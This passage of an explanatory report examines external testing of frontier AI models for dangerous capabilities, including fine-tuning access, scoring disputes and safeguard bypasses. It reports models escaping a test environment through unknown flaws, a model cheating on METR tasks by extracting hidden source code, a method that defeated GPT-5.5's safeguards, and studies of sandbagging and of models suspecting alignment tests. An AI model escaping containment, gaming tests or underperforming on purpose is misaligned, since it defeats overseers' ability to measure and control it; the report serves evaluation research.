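The incidents don't settle whether developers or outsiders should do this work, because moving the tests from one kind of organization to another would not have fixed every problem. Models got out of OpenAI's own environment by finding unknown flaws, Irregular left a connection open by mistake, and AISI allowed the access on purpose.

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, then resumed them with new conditions for the testers. By default, tests now run in an isolated environment with no internet access, and testers have to verify the isolation before each evaluation. They should also check that every task is solvable, tell the model exactly what is off limits and monitor each run as it happens. Anthropic will consider allowing internet access where a test needs it, if it can reliably detect and stop a model that does something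 off limits.

AISI also paused its most dangerous hacking tests. By October 1 it could resume most of its evaluations, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and changing how it designs tests (UK AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AISI, 2026) adds that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. This matters especially for a fine-tuned model, because the training may have weakened its own restraint.

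Fine-tuning requires either the weights or a service that can change them. Sending a leading model's weights to several outside testers would create more places to steal them from. It is safer for the developer to do the fine-tuning on its own isolated computers and delete the fine-tuned version when it is no longer needed.

A developer working alone could choose weak training data or stop training early, and then report that fine-tuning had added little. Outsiders could guard against that by choosing some of the data, keeping the final test questions secret and reading the transcripts. METR had a limited form of this role in the gpt-oss study.

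## What does a higher score from outsiders prove about the developer's testing?

An outsider who trains a released model and beats the developer's score has shown that the model, or something made from it, can do more than the developer reported. To show that the developer tested badly, the outsider also needs evidence that reasonable testing before release would have produced a score high enough to change the decision about safeguards.

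OpenAI accepts much of this standard. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) calls avoidable under-elicitation "a measurement failure", because a score doesn't measure a capability if the set-up kept the model from showing it. The qualifier "avoidable" is needed because nobody can bring out everything a model will ever be able to do.

### Six conditions

A higher outside score counts against the developer only to the extent that these things are true:

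1. The outsider tested the same version of the model, or one made from it.
2. Both sides used the same test and scored it the same way.
3. The outsider's method was known when the developer released the model.
4. The method cost no more than the assumed attacker could afford.
5. It needed only the kind of access that the developer offered or should have expected.
6. The higher score would have changed the decision about a capability threshold.

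The first condition can fail because developers often keep training a model while outsiders test it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that a model may change significantly in the last 20 business days before release. Giving outsiders more time therefore makes it more likely that the two sides test different versions. If the outsider had a later version, the extra points may come from training the developer did after its own test. In that case, the developer can be criticized only for not testing again.

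Differences in scoring can be far larger than anything fine-tuning is likely to add. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. On one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on how it treated these attempts:

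| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Two testers could report 11 hours and 270 hours from the same transcripts, though neither had brought out more of the model's ability. When outsiders and the developer score answers differently, a higher outside score isn't evidence that the developer tested poorly until someone scores both sets of answers the same way.

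Applying the third condition risks judging the developer in hindsight. If somebody gets a higher score in 2027 with a training method invented that year, that doesn't make the developer careless in 2026. The developer may still have left too small a margin for later improvements in methods, and it should test the model again. But a developer can't say it didn't know about a method it already recommends to others. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking tests when the software around it condensed the record of earlier steps, and the company now gives outside testers specific advice on elicitation.

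Beth Barnes, whose team tested GPT-4 before its release, suggested a way to account for future methods in *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a June 2023 interview. Developers would have to argue that their models would stay below the danger threshold even after expected improvements in tools and elicitation. Someone would later check those predictions, and a developer that had underestimated progress might have to test more often. This would make outside scores much easier to interpret. If a developer measures 42% and predicts that nobody will get past 55% within a year, then no matter who invented the method, an outsider's score of 68% that year would show that the prediction was wrong.

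The resources a method requires matter because an outsider can sometimes get a higher score just by using more of them. In a hacking test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which OpenAI cites, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and it was still rising at the highest budget. If an outsider used more resources than the developer assumed an attacker would have, the developer's test may have been adequate for that attacker. A critic would then have to argue that the developer assumed too weak an attacker.

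A low success rate can also make an attack look less practical than it is. An attack that works 2% of the time at $50 per attempt costs $2,500 on average for each success, which many criminals could afford if failed attempts carry no risk. OpenAI therefore recommends that testers consider the expected cost per success where repeated attempts are possible. Barnes hoped auditors would get a base model and a budget, set in advance, to spend on improving it. Everyone would then know which later results had stayed within that budget.

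An outsider who downloaded published weights easily meets the access condition. If the method needed weights that the developer kept private, the high score shows what someone who stole them could do, and the criticism is at least partly about security.

The sixth condition fails most often for the strongest models, because developers already treat them as dangerous. In December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their cyber safeguards disabled, had solved Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, which had no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI had already rated both models Critical for hacking, so the result couldn't raise the rating. A higher score that changes no decision may still reveal a poor testing method, which matters if the developer used the same method for a claim closer to a threshold.

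### Splitting a 26-point gap

The invented model in the earlier example refused 60 of 200 test questions. Suppose its developer reports a score of 42%, counting refusals as wrong. A version without refusals scores 60%, and an outsider who fine-tunes the model gets 68%.

The outsider beat the developer by 26 points, but 18 of those come from removing refusals and only eight from training. Whether the developer is to blame depends on the score that it had set as its danger threshold:

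| Threshold | Without refusals: 60% | After fine-tuning: 68% | Verdict on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Above | Above | It wrongly placed the model below the threshold and needed no training to find out |
| 65% | Below | Above | It is at fault only if it should have fine-tuned the model |
| 75% | Below | Below | It understated the model's ability, but its decision stands |

With the threshold at 50%, the outsider's training is irrelevant. The developer's own transcripts contained 60 refusals, so the true score could have been as high as 72%, and the developer had no basis for ruling out a score above the threshold. That should have worried the developer, which could then have built a version without refusals.

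A score above the 65% threshold is hard to interpret. If the developer published the weights and the outsider used a known method on a modest budget, the developer should have tried something similar. If people could reach the model only through a chat window, they couldn't have fine-tuned it, and the main remaining worries are theft of the weights and sandbagging. The evidence is also weak, because a score of 68% on 200 questions is only six correct answers above the threshold. The standard error is about 3.3 points, so a different set of similar questions could easily have put the fine-tuned model below 65%.

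If the outsider scores 75%, the developer made the right decision for a partly wrong reason. It believed it had a margin of 33 points, but the outsider's result shows a margin of only seven. If the developer plans to keep the model on sale for another year while training methods improve, it should test again.

An outsider may know only the overall scores, 42% for the original model and 68% for the fine-tuned one, because few people get a version without refusals. They can still separate the effect of training from the effect of removing refusals if the developer publishes its result for each question. The original model answered 140 questions and got 84 right, or 60%. Suppose the fine-tuned model gets 95 of the same 140 right, or 68%. Removing refusals can't explain that gain, since the original model answered all of these questions. If training helped equally on the 60 refused questions,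 it added about 8 points to the overall score, and removing refusals added the other 18.

The eight points equal 16 questions. If two equally able models each took a separate set of 200 questions, their scores would differ by at least eight points about one time in ten. Giving both models the same questions allows a more precise comparison if the testers report how many answers changed from wrong to right and how many changed from right to wrong.

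### An outsider can confirm a score that is too low

Outside testing can also make a misleading score look trustworthy. Suppose the outsider in this example has only the public product, which refuses the same 60 questions, and also gets 42%. A news story might call this independent confirmation, even though both testers made the same mistake and the model could have scored 60% without refusals. With the threshold at 50%, both scores would support the wrong rating.

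This can easily happen when evaluators get no special access. Charnock and colleagues note that safeguards on a commercial model can hide its true abilities, and that limits on the number of requests may leave testers with too little data. An outsider in this position can still usefully report what the public product did and how many times it refused, so that readers can see how much higher the true score might be.

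A version without safeguards prevents this error unless the model is underperforming on purpose, in which case the developer and the outsider may get the same low score. OpenAI's playbook describes how Apollo Research, an AI safety lab, tested GPT-5.5 for this by giving it reason to think that high scores might block its release or lead to the removal of its knowledge. The model still answered correctly, which is reassuring. But in 52% of these samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, so it might behave differently when it doesn't suspect one.

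### Getting past safeguards is a different result

Outsiders often report how frequently they got a model to comply with harmful requests. This tests the safeguards, and a high rate doesn't show that the answers were any good. OpenAI's playbook treats safeguard strength and model capability as separate claims that need different tests.

Bypass rates alone can put models in the wrong order of risk from a patient attacker. Suppose one model has safeguards that always fail, but it can solve only 10% of dangerous tasks. Another has safeguards that fail 5% of the time, but it can solve 90%. A single request is more likely to get a useful answer from the first model, at 10% against 4.5%. But someone who can make 50 independent attempts at each task without being noticed has a 92% chance of getting past the second model's safeguards at least once, and that model is far more capable.

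AISI's experts found a single approach that defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards across all the malicious hacking requests that OpenAI had supplied. This was serious evidence against the safeguards, but it didn't show that OpenAI had underestimated the model's hacking ability. To measure that, a tester would have to check whether the resulting attacks worked.

A model's refusal rate and its test scores can be largely independent. Variants of GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, refused at very different rates but had similar virology scores. SecureBio considers refusal training important even behind a good filter, because users may get past the filter and OpenAI may switch it off for trusted customers.

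Fine-tuning makes bypass rates even harder to interpret. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that fine-tuned models can respond to safety prompts with incoherent text. Automated judges rated such text unreliably, and the apparent effect of fine-tuning could change with the benchmark or judge. If an outsider reports that fine-tuning raised the share of "unsafe" answers from 5% to 80%, the model may be no more capable than before, or even less capable.

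A bypass does count against a developer that released a dangerous model because it believed the safeguards would work. That developer may have measured the model's ability correctly and still wrongly decided to release it. If the developer had correctly ruled out the dangerous ability, a bypass would give an attacker little of value.

### What outsiders can do in practice

Most outside evaluators cannot test what fine-tuning adds. When Barnes's team tested GPT-4, they had no way to fine-tune it. They looked for problems they thought training would remove, such as made-up facts, and corrected these by hand to see whether the model could then finish the task. Sometimes the model produced several options and a person picked the best. Because the model had no good way to use the internet, a person also browsed for it, following its instructions.

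These workarounds were a crude substitute for fine-tuning. They could make the model look too capable, because a person can fix every mistake of a certain kind while training may only make such mistakes rarer. They could also understate what fine-tuning would achieve, since training might have taught the model skills that it doesn't gain from having its mistakes corrected. Barnes hoped that future testers would "just do the fine-tuning".

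Charnock and colleagues' taxonomy, published in January 2026, describes what evaluators would need for that. It distinguishes three depths of access to a model and combines them with the amount of information that the developer shares:

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 ("black-box") | Send it requests, possibly with filters off or using a helpful-only version, and read its reasoning | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
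| AL2 ("grey-box") | Also fine-tune it on their own data, see the probabilities behind its answers and observe some of its internal workings | Substantial | Releases with significant jumps in ability |
| AL3 ("white-box") | Also inspect and change its internal workings, and design their own training objective | Comprehensive | Step changes in ability, or when release depends on the result |

An evaluator with black-box access could find that the invented model scores 60% without refusals, but would need grey-box access to find the 68% score. If the threshold were 65%, the evaluator with black-box access would agree with the developer's rating and never see the result that might overturn it.

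The researchers believe that these levels match three standards in the European Union's Code of Practice, which requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. They equate AL1 with "best practice" and AL2 with "the state of the art". If they are right, a developer that offers only a helpful-only version falls short of the state of the art. The Code doesn't specify what each standard involves.

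Recent practice is mostly at the first level. When METR, which grew out of Barnes's team, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it could send requests to the final model and a railfree version and read the model's raw reasoning. METR's list of what OpenAI provided doesn't include fine-tuning. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra also relied on versions that OpenAI had prepared.

Outside evaluators also have little time. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but Apollo and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. SecureBio had 18 days with GPT-6.2 Astra, only 15 of which were weekdays.

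Developers have reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning could give evaluators, or anyone who steals their files, dangerous training data and knowledge of how to defeat safeguards. Evaluators could also misuse the model. The researchers think developers can greatly reduce these risks by offering fine-tuning through a controlled service that keeps the weights on the developer's computers. This seems practical, since developers have sold such services to ordinary customers.

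Outsiders with good access may be unable to publish what they find. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

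METR also relied on OpenAI's evidence when it concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. Its own measurement was too uncertain to settle the question, so it based its conclusion partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other scores that OpenAI had shared. If OpenAI had underestimated the model in those tests, METR could have repeated the mistake.

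In November 2026, OpenAI went further and agreed to let outsiders work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations: Apollo Research, METR, the interpretability company Goodfire and the nonprofit research lab Transluce. According to the company's announcement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), assessors may get access to unfinished models, source code, and training and evaluation data, depending on what each assessment needs.

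This is far deeper access than outsiders usually get, but the first assessments are mainly about how models behave:

- Apollo will place six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains.
- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. The two also plan a further test of OpenAI's monitoring.
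- Goodfire will analyze the internal workings of models, chiefly to help OpenAI's researchers.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the company's tests for deception, manipulation and cheating.

None of these aims includes fine-tuning a model on biology or hacking to check whether OpenAI rated it correctly. Apollo's work could still be relevant to capability scores if Apollo finds that models hide what they can do. The assessors will also have model versions and computing power on site, so a later phase could include fine-tuning without sending the weights elsewhere.

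The conditions limit what the public would learn from such a study. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access, may request redactions and has barred Transluce from publishing results on models used only inside the company. Transluce can publish which requests OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions. It is also giving its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

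In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-level" access. Transluce says its own access isn't comparable to that. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the program falls far short of the promise. Mowshowitz agrees, but welcomes the program as a voluntary step with credible partners.

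### Is there a real case?

There appears to be no well-documented case from 2025 or 2026 in which outsiders fine-tuned a model, or used a version without safeguards, and scored markedly higher than the developer had reported on the same dangerous-capability test.

The best-documented large gap is in SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra on evading DNA screening, between the railfree version's 69.8% and the zero that a version refusing every request would get. The six conditions give a mixed result:

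| Condition | GPT-6.2 Astra on DNA screening |
|---|---|
| Same version | Yes, apart from the safeguards |
| Same test and scoring | Yes, but SecureBio produced both results, so neither contradicts a score from OpenAI |
| Known method | Yes, OpenAI made the railfree version itself |
| Affordable for the attacker | Unclear, because an attacker would have to defeat the safeguards or steal the model |
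| Expected access | Yes for a test of what happens if safeguards fail, since OpenAI supplied the version for testing |
| Changed decision | No, OpenAI rated the model High for biology anyway |

The charge against OpenAI's capability testing therefore fails, despite a gap of almost 70 points.

Kimi K3.1 Pro comes closer in one respect, because its developer, Moonshot, published a score for the released model that outsiders could try to beat. But Moonshot itself produced the higher score that Constantin reported for a version trained without the cuts. The model came out only in October 2026, so outsiders have had little time to fine-tune it and publish results.

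British and American government testers examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July. Their joint study, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), used ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a complete working attack. Moonshot's own figure for Kimi K3 comes from a different test, so even a much higher score on ExploitBench wouldn't contradict it.

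Outsiders restored some risky abilities in Evo 2 by fine-tuning it. This is mainly evidence against filtering the training data as a safeguard, and it doesn't show that the developers measured the released model incorrectly.

In 2026, the most striking sign that a developer had underestimated a model was an accident, the break-in at Hugging Face, rather than a higher score from an outsider.

The lack of a clear case does not prove that developers test well. Outsiders rarely get to fine-tune the leading closed models, and nondisclosure agreements can delay or block bad news. Many developers of open models publish too little about their dangerous-capability tests for anyone to contradict them. Researchers who made a model much better at biology might also keep the details private to avoid helping attackers.

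Suppose, using invented numbers, that a clear case had a 20% chance of becoming public if developers' testing was poor and a 5% chance if it was good. Someone who began by thinking poor and good testing equally likely should lower the probability of poor testing only from 50% to about 46% after seeing no such case. The change will be small whenever outsiders have little chance of finding and publishing a conflict.

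Even a published conflict might be hard to judge. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 20 evaluation reports from developers and outside testers, dated October 2023 to February 2025. They scored each report from 0 to 2 on how well it described the testers' access and resources, including whether safeguards were on and how much time and computing power the testers had. The average score was 0.35. Thirteen reports gave no such details, and none gave a full account.
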